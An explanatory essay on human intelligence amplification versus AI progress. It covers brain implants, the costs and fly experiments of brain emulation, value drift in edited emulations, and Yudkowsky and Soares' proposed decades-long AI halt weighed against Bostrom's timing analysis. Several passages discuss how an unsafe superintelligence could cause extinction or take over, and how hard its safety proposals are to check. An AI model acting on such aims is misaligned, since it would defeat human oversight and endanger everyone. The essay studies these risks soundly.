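Physical skills would also be hard to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to fit the new person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes, but the pianist developed it with their own over years of practice. Stimulation might speed up that practice but could not simply replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain, so the objection is weaker for the kinds of knowledge researchers need most.

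Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out brain–computer interfaces, but they compare them to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not in 1908, when the Model T Ford appeared. They also think that even a partial understanding of the brain's data formats might help AI researchers before it helped people. They still support human augmentation, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger from AI without having to match it.

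### Extra memory and parallel thoughts

The best reply to these objections is that a closer link might improve thinking itself, which a bit rate does not measure. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among about 30 legal moves communicates roughly five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A beginner and a grandmaster would have the same rate, but the grandmaster would choose better moves. Similarly, an implant that gave people a larger working memory could make them far better at mathematics even if they typed no faster.

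Thinking in parallel might help even more. Zheng and Meister note that chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, and that nobody knows why the brain works this way. In an interview with Scientific American, Meister imagines having 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. A person who could do that might examine 1,000 lines of play simultaneously. In the same article, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, doubts that any neural engineering could bypass the speed limit on conscious thought.

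Those parallel thoughts would also have to be combined. A thousand streams would produce 10,000 bits per second in total, but a person who can attend to only 10 bits per second would be aware of a thousandth of that. Either something outside awareness would have to combine the results, or the person would have to read summaries and choose among them. People who supervise teams of AI agents already read such summaries on a screen.

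No company has shown an implant that adds memory or parallel thought in this way. The cursor and speech trials measure control and communication, so they provide no evidence that anyone reasons better with an implant. One reply to *We have to Upgrade* argues that large gains would be hard to achieve in adults because many differences in ability arise while the brain is developing. That does not rule out adding capacity from outside the brain, but the most obvious source is a computer running AI.

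### An amplified person or an AI with a person attached

Suppose an implant sends a person's question to an AI and returns the answer so smoothly that it feels like a memory. The person would seem much more intelligent, and might feel that way too. Whether the *person* has become more intelligent cannot depend only on what the new part is made of, because if a chip replaced damaged brain tissue involved in memory and did the same job, we would still regard the memories as that person's own.

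A better test is to disconnect the person and ask the computer the same questions. If the AI's answers are equally good, the person contributes nothing to the thinking, and the system is an AI with a person attached. If the answers get worse because the AI relied on the person's knowledge or judgement, the person is still part of the thinking. This is the same as the test for synergy, and using an implant instead of a keyboard doesn't make it easier to pass.

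Speech implants already raise the question of how much of the thinking is the user's own, because their language models help choose the words. If the model completes a sentence from its first few words, the participant communicates faster but does less of the composing. The sentence can still be the participant's own if they read it and agree with it. Checking the computer's work gets harder as it takes on more difficult thinking. A yes-or-no approval carries at most one bit, so a person communicating at ten bits per second could in theory approve ten proposals a second, but could not understand them at that speed.

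If the computer does all the added thinking and the combined system is superhuman, the computer must already be superhuman, or very close to it, without the person, so amplification would not have outpaced machine progress. An interface could put amplification ahead only while the brain still supplied something the machine lacked. The same reply to *We have to Upgrade* predicts that this period would last no more than a few weeks or months after human-level AI arrives, because the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same.

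## Brain emulation

Brain emulation, unlike an implant, would move the mind itself into software, so it is the only human-derived route that could improve as fast as machines do. An operator could copy an emulated person like any other program, speed them up with faster chips and edit them directly. The skull would no longer limit the brain's size, and a new emulation would not need 20 years to mature. If one emulated physicist studied for a decade, every copy made afterward would start with that education.

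If a laboratory ran 1,000 copies of one researcher at 10 times human speed, they would do 10,000 person-years of work each year. But each copy would live through only ten years in that time, so a problem that needs 50 years of one mind's continuous thought would still take five years, however many copies there were. The copies would also start with the same blind spots, so if the original researcher would never think of the idea needed to solve a problem, all 1,000 may fail. Among 1,000 different people who each had an independent 1% chance of solving it, somebody would almost certainly succeed.

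Running an emulation faster would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require edits that improve how the emulation thinks. Researchers could test each edit more easily by trying it on a separate copy, but they would still have to work out what to change.

### Mapping the wiring

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the actual memory, or would report that it had none.

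Building an emulation means imaging a chemically preserved brain, tracing its wiring, working out how each cell behaves and running the result on a computer. The imaging destroys the brain, because technicians cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, only for small animals. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections (synapses). MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a later map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which let scientists compare the sexes synapse by synapse. For the mouse, the largest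 dense map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar human sample covers about a millionth of the brain, and as of a 2025 report, people had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 neurons.

The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the cost of a whole brain:

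| Cost per neuron | Fruit fly (140,000 neurons) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

Mammals' neurons are larger and branch more than those of flies and fish, so the mouse and human figures are probably too low. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 microscopes for about five years. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Machine progress helps this route too, because AI has since reduced the errors so much that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that checking would cost about as much as imaging.

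Imaging is harder to automate away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. With faster optics, which nobody has yet combined with the sharpest version of the method, 16,000 microscopes might scan a human brain in a year for around $4 billion. The method can also label some synaptic proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

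### What the fly models can do

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering image of a brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, and software turned the activity of a few hand-picked output neurons into commands such as "walk forward". Existing controllers for walking and grooming then moved the body.

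A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it touched sugar would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that even random signals can look like fly behaviour when the body corrects them. Eon acknowledged most of these limits in its technical post.

In November, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reported a stricter test, which connected models of two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, to simulated bodies. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the signal between them. Without added controllers, both flies extended the proboscis in every run when sugar touched their mouthparts, and their legs resisted a push.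 But neither fly could hold itself up, walk on six legs or fly stably until Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers.

Muñoz Arias scrambled the wiring in several ways to find out which results depended on it. The feeding response disappeared when neurons connected to the wrong types of cell, but survived when they connected to different cells of the right type. This makes a generic fly easier to model, but it doesn't help anyone copy a *particular* fly, whose memories may depend on the details that don't affect the feeding response.

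*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the leg circuits of two male flies with rewired versions. Many of the rewired circuits had stronger rhythms than the real ones, so rhythm alone is weak evidence that a model accurately represents the fly. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles alternate. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the two flies scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired circuits scored about 0.15 and 0.08.

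The wiring clearly matters, but so do the equations for the cells. In Muñoz Arias's experiments, leg circuits made of spiking neurons produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. When Muñoz Arias instead gave each neuron a smoothly varying firing rate and drove the circuits with a smooth command, the male fly's circuits oscillated in about five of its six legs. Both versions used the same wiring diagram, which does not specify which equations are right.

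Recordings from living brains could help settle that, but no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's nervous system and 1% of a mouse's brain. Most are too slow to detect individual spikes.

### The slow processes inside neurons

The largest scientific gap concerns how neurons change over time. A signal passes through a neuron in milliseconds, and biologists have known the basic equations for this process for decades. But synapses also strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on proteins and gene activity inside the cell. A connectome records the state of the connections when the animal died, but not the rules by which they change.

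Most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a person emulated with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. They could not do research, because they would forget each result before they could build on it. The 10,000 person-years in the example therefore depend on emulating how connections change during learning, which is the part of the brain's working that scientists understand least.

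These rules are hard to measure because any method with enough resolution to show a synapse's molecules destroys the tissue, so each cell can be measured only once. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them after different delays and compare the results. The memo puts the cost of a million such measurements at about $100 million, and of a hundred million at $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, or whether neurons in a dish change as they do in a brain.

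Small errors in an emulation could matter a great deal. Antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might think and feel as the original person would after years on an unknown drug.

One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* is more optimistic, because artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and large brains seem to depend less on any single neuron. Another replies that random errors tend to cancel out, but an error that affects every synapse in the same way does not. For example, a tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole experience. The brain's robustness therefore suggests that an emulation could tolerate a few missing synapses, but not that it would work with the wrong learning rule.

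It is also unclear whether scans capture what a person knows. Carboncopies describes a $100,000 prize, which nobody has won, for the first convincing demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain.

### The cost of running a person

Emulating a mouse brain would take fairly little hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would need one or two terabytes of memory, which would fit on a handful of today's best AI chips. But researchers still lack the necessary data about the mouse's brain.

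Computing hardware is also a serious obstacle to emulating a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, mainly to store the state of its synapses. Uncompressed, that state would take up 3 to 5 petabytes and fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so even the estimate of 20,000 is somewhat optimistic. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulated person on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

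Speed is limited too. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At 10 times human speed, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, but the calculations alone take about 11. The memo therefore gives about five times human speed as the practical limit.

The laboratory with 1,000 copies would need 20 million chips, about half the memo's estimate of the world's supply at the end of 2026. The chips would cost $350 billion a year. Running at five times human speed, the copies would do 5,000 person-years of thinking in that time, at $70 million each. An hour of thought would cost about 40 times what a senior professional earns in an hour, so costs would have to halve more than five times before an emulation was as cheap as the person it was copied from.

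Cheaper chips would bring brain emulation closer, but they would help AI just as much. The chips needed for one emulation could already run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. AI also gains from better algorithms, which would help emulations much less because an emulation has to keep the brain's own algorithms to remain an emulation.

Human brain emulation also looks too slow to outpace AI. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that complete emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly are three to eight years away. Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls this goal ambitious, which probably understates the difficulty. The memo forecasts that AI will reach human level, probably within ten years, before a human brain can be emulated. Even if highly capable AI then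 took over the research, a human emulation would take at least about another year, because cells need months to mature in a dish and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before they destroyed a human brain.

More money could change this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to spread mapping methods across biology. The project's budget is less than a tenth of what Merge Labs raised for brain interfaces.

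### Would it speed up AI instead?

AI developers can use partial knowledge of the brain long before anyone can emulate a person. A reply to *We have to Upgrade* gives the example of cortical columns, small repeating units of the cortex. Someone who worked out the algorithm they run could build it into an AI without scanning anybody. An emulation would need that algorithm, a complete scan of one person, and proof that the copy was faithful. If AI developers can learn something important from the brain, brain-like AI is therefore likely to come before emulation.

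This objection is stronger when applied to the brain's learning rules. If people learn from far fewer examples than today's AI, as Benson-Tilsen argues, biologists would look for the reason in the slow changes in synapses. Emulation researchers must explain those changes before they can succeed, so the discovery they need most may also be the one most useful to AI developers.

Brain maps seem to have given AI little so far. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated fly that its designers built around a real fly's wiring and then trained. But Guan and colleagues cite work in which the apparent advantages of real wiring in trained networks largely disappeared when compared with scrambled networks that had the same number of connections per neuron. They also cite a simulated fly that walked realistically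 when a worm's connectome controlled it through trained software. In these cases, most of the benefit came from the training.

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This is an average, so it could reflect a small chance of a large effect, such as a one in 365 chance of bringing AI forward by a year.

How much the objection matters depends on why AI might be slow to arrive. If current methods are enough, AI will arrive without help from neuroscience, and emulation will come too late to compete. If AI stalls because it lacks some idea that the brain uses, emulation has time to matter, but its by-products are also most dangerous in this case. Emulation would be safest to pursue if AI were slow for some other reason, such as a legal limit on its development.

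### A safer kind of superintelligence

Supporters of emulation answer that it appeals to them less for its speed than because an emulated person would start with human values instead of having to acquire them in training. Developers could emulate someone trustworthy, copy the emulation and enhance the copies gradually, checking each step. The reply to *We have to Upgrade* proposes doing this with the help of early human-level AI. It describes this approach as more promising than brain implants and suggests it could lead to enormous superintelligent minds of human origin.

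Under that plan, machines would reach human level first, and people would then use them to build human successors before anyone built more capable machines. Every other developer would have to hold back in the meantime, even though their AI would be cheaper and easier to improve. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* judges such restraint unlikely without a worldwide moratorium.

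The memo also questions whether an emulated person would be safer than other AI. Researchers can already inspect and test language models extensively, and they could design a new system to be predictable. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would face circumstances no human has experienced, such as waking up as one of a thousand copies with great power over the world. Supporters of emulation can fairly reply that people understand human motives far better than any machine's. But that knowledge comes from people with ordinary bodies and lives, and it applies to an emulation only as far as the copy is faithful.

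### Is an emulation human?

Eon's critics and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, disagree about what an upload is. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares uploading a brain to uploading a photo, where the file on the computer is the photo itself. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The critics object that any brain model built on real anatomy would then count as a partial upload. Carboncopies calls a copy a generic model if it doesn't carry an individual's own memories or synaptic strengths.

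Even if the copy does carry them, the scan has killed the original person. But amplification does not require the copy to be the same person. Embryo selection makes no living person more intelligent either, and the children it produces are plainly human. If superhuman minds only have to be human in origin, an emulation can qualify as a descendant of the person whose brain was scanned. This would be true even of 1,000 copies, which become different people as they live different lives and so cannot all be identical to the original.

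The expense of a faithful emulation could weaken that connection, because its owner would want to train a smaller network to imitate it, a process known as distillation. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's useful work might take only about a thousandth of the computation that a detailed emulation needs. But a network trained to match a person's behaviour is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, much like the model trained on a diary. It might correctly predict what the person would do in the next few seconds but not how their beliefs would develop over years.

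The scrambling in the fly experiments suggests a way to tell how much of the person is left in a system built from a brain scan. If an engineer scrambled everything that came from the scan and the system did its work just as well, its abilities would come from the engineering, and it would be an AI despite its origin.

### Edited copies

An emulation needs edits to become more intelligent than the original, and each edit could also change what it cares about. Making someone much more intelligent is a bigger intervention than giving them a drug that alters mood or memory. Drives and emotions depend heavily on structures beneath the cortex, which have more varied cells than the cortex and would take more work to model, so a project that aimed first at good reasoning might get the motives wrong.

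Even a small risk per edit adds up over many edits. Suppose each edit makes a copy 10% more productive and has a 1% chance of changing its values without anyone noticing. A thousandfold gain takes 73 edits, and the chance of no unnoticed change in values is 0.99⁷³, or about 48%. Competition would increase the risk, because a company that tried many edits and kept the most productive copies might favour those that cared about little except work.

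Software offers protections that biology lacks. Developers could store the original emulation, compare it with each edited version and undo a change that went wrong. Unedited copies could supervise the edited ones while running at the same speed, though they might still fail to understand a mind much more intelligent than their own. Testing would also raise a moral problem that ordinary software does not, because every discarded version might be a person.

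## Halting AI until people are smarter

Genetic selection, implants and brain emulation all look too slow to overtake AI at its present pace. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and want an international agreement to shut down frontier AI development. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. During the shutdown, scientists would raise human intelligence, and the people they enhanced would then work out how to build a safe superintelligence.

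Yudkowsky and Soares do not think amplification would let people win a race against AI. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they call trying to keep up with AI "doomed". If an implant let a person run ten computers by thought, an AI could run a million, ten thousand times faster. If the AI industry is still operating, they also do not expect amplified people to find a safe design before it builds an unsafe one. Under their plan, people would outpace machines only because the law had halted AI development. Relative speed would no longer matter, but enough people would have to reach a certain level of ability, and have time to use it, before the halt ended.

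### Why greater ability might be enough

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, contains most of the case for amplified researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that giving a superintelligence safe aims is a solvable problem, but that people today cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Those mistakes did not stop chemistry from developing, because a failed experiment harmed few people, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

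Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would do this more reliably. They would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever but wrong ideas to work. They would also start with ordinary human motives, unlike an AI.

This argument is the designer version of the amplification claim, restricted to safe minds, and the success of AI built without understanding does not refute it. But the argument works only if amplification improves judgement as well as problem-solving. Genetic scores are based on short reasoning tests and years of schooling, and neither measures how well people recognise their own errors. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They recommend pursuing several other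 plans alongside it, and say that people who reject amplification can still support a halt.

Benson-Tilsen sets the threshold at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, one person in a billion is above six standard deviations and about one in 800 billion is above seven, so probably nobody has ever reached that level. He thinks making AI safe involves philosophical problems too hard for the present population to solve in the decades available. He would not aim higher than seven standard deviations, because every further change to how a child develops adds risk.

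If 10,000 children had an average expected IQ of 175, with the usual spread around that average, about 230 of them would be above 205. Getting a thousand such people would take about 44,000 births. These figures assume that the bell curve holds far beyond the range where anyone has tested it. The threshold of 205, seven standard deviations above the population mean, is also a guess about how much intelligence an unsolved problem requires. Ordinary researchers might solve it in 50 years, in which case the halt alone would be enough, or even people with an IQ of 205 might fail.

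### How long the halt would have to last

The halt has to cover the time needed to develop a safe method of amplification, the time the children need to grow up, and the time they need to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say the last part could take "years or decades". With ten years for the method and ten to twenty for the research, the schedule looks like this:

| Stage | Years needed | Complete, if work began in 2026 |
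|---|---|---|
| Developing a safe method | 10 | 2036 |
| Pregnancy, childhood and education | 21–26 | 2057–2062 |
| Solving the safety problem | 10–20 | 2067–2082 |

The total is 41 to 56 years. Progress on the method before a halt begins would shorten the halt by the same amount, so even people who expect no halt soon have a reason to fund the biology now.

Amplifying adults could remove the longest stage, the wait for children to grow up. About 260,000 people in the world should be at least four standard deviations above the mean, so a treatment that added three more would bring many of them to Benson-Tilsen's threshold. But three standard deviations is his optimistic ceiling for editing genes in adult brains, and nobody has yet shown any gain.

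### What the agreement would prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22, but people could keep using existing AI. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

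To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would check how larger collections were being used. Violators would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project if necessary.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, and over several decades this may be its most important part. If new algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, in less than seven years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 100 times as much computation. If the restrictions slowed this to one halving every ten years, it would take 66 years, longer than the plan needs. But inspectors would find algorithm research much harder to detect than a building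 full of chips.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did slow down in 2026, but by far less than a halt until people are smarter would require. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

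Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining delayed the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continued while the training run was paused. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a fair description of how far the pause might set Anthropic back (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

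Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects rules of this kind to have a larger effect, since they would slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Even so, the AI Futures Project wants far more. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. These are the estimated effects beside the length of halt that amplification would need:

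| Measure | Effect | What the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| The United States halts alone | About 6 months | Time until a Chinese company catches up |
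| The United States and China halt, others do not | About 2 years | Time until the next competitor catches up |
| AI Futures Project's plan | About 14 years | Arrival of superintelligence |
| Halt and amplification | 41–56 years | Arrival of superintelligence |

A child conceived in 2026 would be only 13 in 2040, so the longest delay that the AI Futures Project proposes would be too short for a genetically selected generation to grow up. It would help adults whose intelligence had been amplified, if a treatment to do that existed.

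Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and he doesn't regard his own delay as a small version of a halt. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The 2026 pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay for safety, but they are weak evidence that anyone would accept a delay of half a century.

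### Would smarter people build AI sooner?

Bostrom considers this question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, starting from the principle that societies should delay technologies that increase the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that reduce it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument, says cognitive enhancement adds to the danger because it is itself a route to superintelligence, but also prepares people for machine superintelligence by helping them solve the problem of controlling it. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* also shows better human brains leading to faster progress in AI and brain emulation.

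Speeding up all research equally therefore doesn't help. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away and a method for controlling it is 40 years away. If amplification doubles the pace of both, superintelligence arrives in 10 years and the method in 20, which is still too late. The method would arrive in time only if amplification sped up work on control at least twice as much as work on AI.

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks leads to the same conclusion. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, so faster progress can reduce it by ending that condition sooner. A step risk comes with a single transition. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers the risk of waiting without AI low compared with the risk of the step to superintelligence. Reaching that step sooner does not make it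 safer, though it might be safer if people are better prepared when they reach it.

There is some reason to expect amplification to help AI safety more than AI capabilities. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen points out that people can build more capable AI by trial and error, because failed attempts kill nobody and builders can learn from them. A safe superintelligence has to work the first time, so its builders depend more on foresight. The history of deep learning supports the point about trial and error, since AI has improved quickly without researchers understanding it well. If computing power limits AI research, very able people would also add less to it than to problems that mainly need thought.

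Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter people to see the danger more clearly. AI researchers can now dismiss outside critics as ignorant of the technology, which would be harder if thousands of obviously more able people agreed with the critics. But some people who already understand the danger still build AI. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, as Scher and colleagues note, and still leads an AI company. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Greater intelligence may not change the minds of people who build AI because they expect their rivals to build it anyway.

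His broadest argument uses Bostrom's reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence should help. The first step is weak because less able people might well build AI later, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that faster growth of knowledge is bad for us. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes their fear that cognitive enhancement would lead to cheaper nuclear bombs and deadlier pathogens.

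A halt largely answers the objection about AI, because the amplified people could not legally use their talents to build it. It does not address the risk from bombs and pathogens. If the halt ended early, the world would still face the danger from AI and would have many people unusually able to make it worse.

### Could a halt hold for decades?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Anthropic has raised the idea of a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI. It said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and showed credibly that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,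 which Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires far less trust than having the two countries inspect each other's data centres.

Once in force, the agreement would have to survive many changes of government. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 44% chance of lasting 41 years and a 32% chance of lasting 56. At 5% a year, those chances fall to 12% and 6%. For it to have at least an even chance of lasting 41 years, the yearly risk of collapse would have to stay below about 1.7%.

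The amplification plan is especially vulnerable if the halt collapses late. If the halt ended after 30 years, the first amplified children would be about 19. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms might have kept improving through permitted or secret work, so AI developers could suddenly make up much of the lost ground. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists such a jump among the ways a pause could make matters worse. He also lists the work moving to less careful countries or the military, governments building oppressive surveillance to enforce the ban, and a temporary pause becoming permanent.

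Supporters can answer that even a failed halt may leave time for other safety work, and that the alternative is a race they expect to end in extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarianism but think the present course carries more. Both points support trying for a halt more than they support relying on a plan that produces nothing for its first 30 years.

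### The lives that delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. At that rate, 2.5 to 3.5 billion people would die during a halt of 41 to 56 years. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

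(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. But the comparison is with never building superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it after a long delay.

Their plan can also be tested under Bostrom's assumptions. If the yearly risk of death stays at one in 40, a person alive today has a 36% chance of surviving a 41-year halt. If superintelligence is completely safe after that, life expectancy under the plan is about 26 years during the halt plus 36% of 1,400 years, or 528 years in all. An immediate launch gives a longer expected life only if its risk is below about 62%. For a 56-year halt, the threshold is 73%.

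The dispute therefore depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence would be if companies built it now. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain, and if they are right, their plan saves more years of life than it loses, even by Bostrom's measure. At the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, it loses far more than it saves. The plan may also fail. Suppose it had only an even chance of producing a safe superintelligence, and otherwise nobody built one. The 41-year halt would then be worth choosing only if the risk of disaster from launching now was above about 80%.

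In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is short, often months or a few years. Long waits look better if medicine improves without superintelligence. In one of his examples, once people are confident that treatments will soon cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years carries the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Existing AI might contribute to such treatments, since a halt would leave it in use.

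All this counts only people who are already alive. In the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the analysis that aims to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Even if only living people count, adding up expected years treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, a bargain that very few would accept.

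### Letting AI do the safety research

AI might solve the safety problem long before a selected generation grew up. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study and can use it to help them. He therefore often favours moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing there, before full deployment. He expects safety to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, with further quick gains for about a year. A safe AI could then develop human amplification much faster than biologists can now, which would reverse the order that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

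They reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be capable enough to be dangerous. They add that developers could not train it properly for this work, because they have no set of correct answers to reward and could not tell whether its proposals were safe. The AI proofs of 2026 weaken the first point a little, since AI systems solved problems that had defeated experts for decades without taking over the world. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has an equivalent check for a safety proposal. Lifland also doubts that anyone, even with AI helping with the research, is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

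The problem of checking remains even when the researchers are human. If only people with an IQ above 205 could understand a design for safe superintelligence, everyone else would have to take their word for it. Others could judge them on familiar grounds, such as their record, their upbringing and whether independent groups of them agreed, which are better grounds than anyone has for trusting a new AI. A halt would also prevent these researchers from studying systems as powerful as the one they meant to build, an opportunity Bostrom considers valuable for safety work.

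### An enhanced elite

The people who designed the first superintelligence could become extremely powerful. Vinge worried in 1993 that amplified people could become a "sinister elite", and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable fear. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They consider this hard but much more feasible than controlling a machine whose workings nobody understands.

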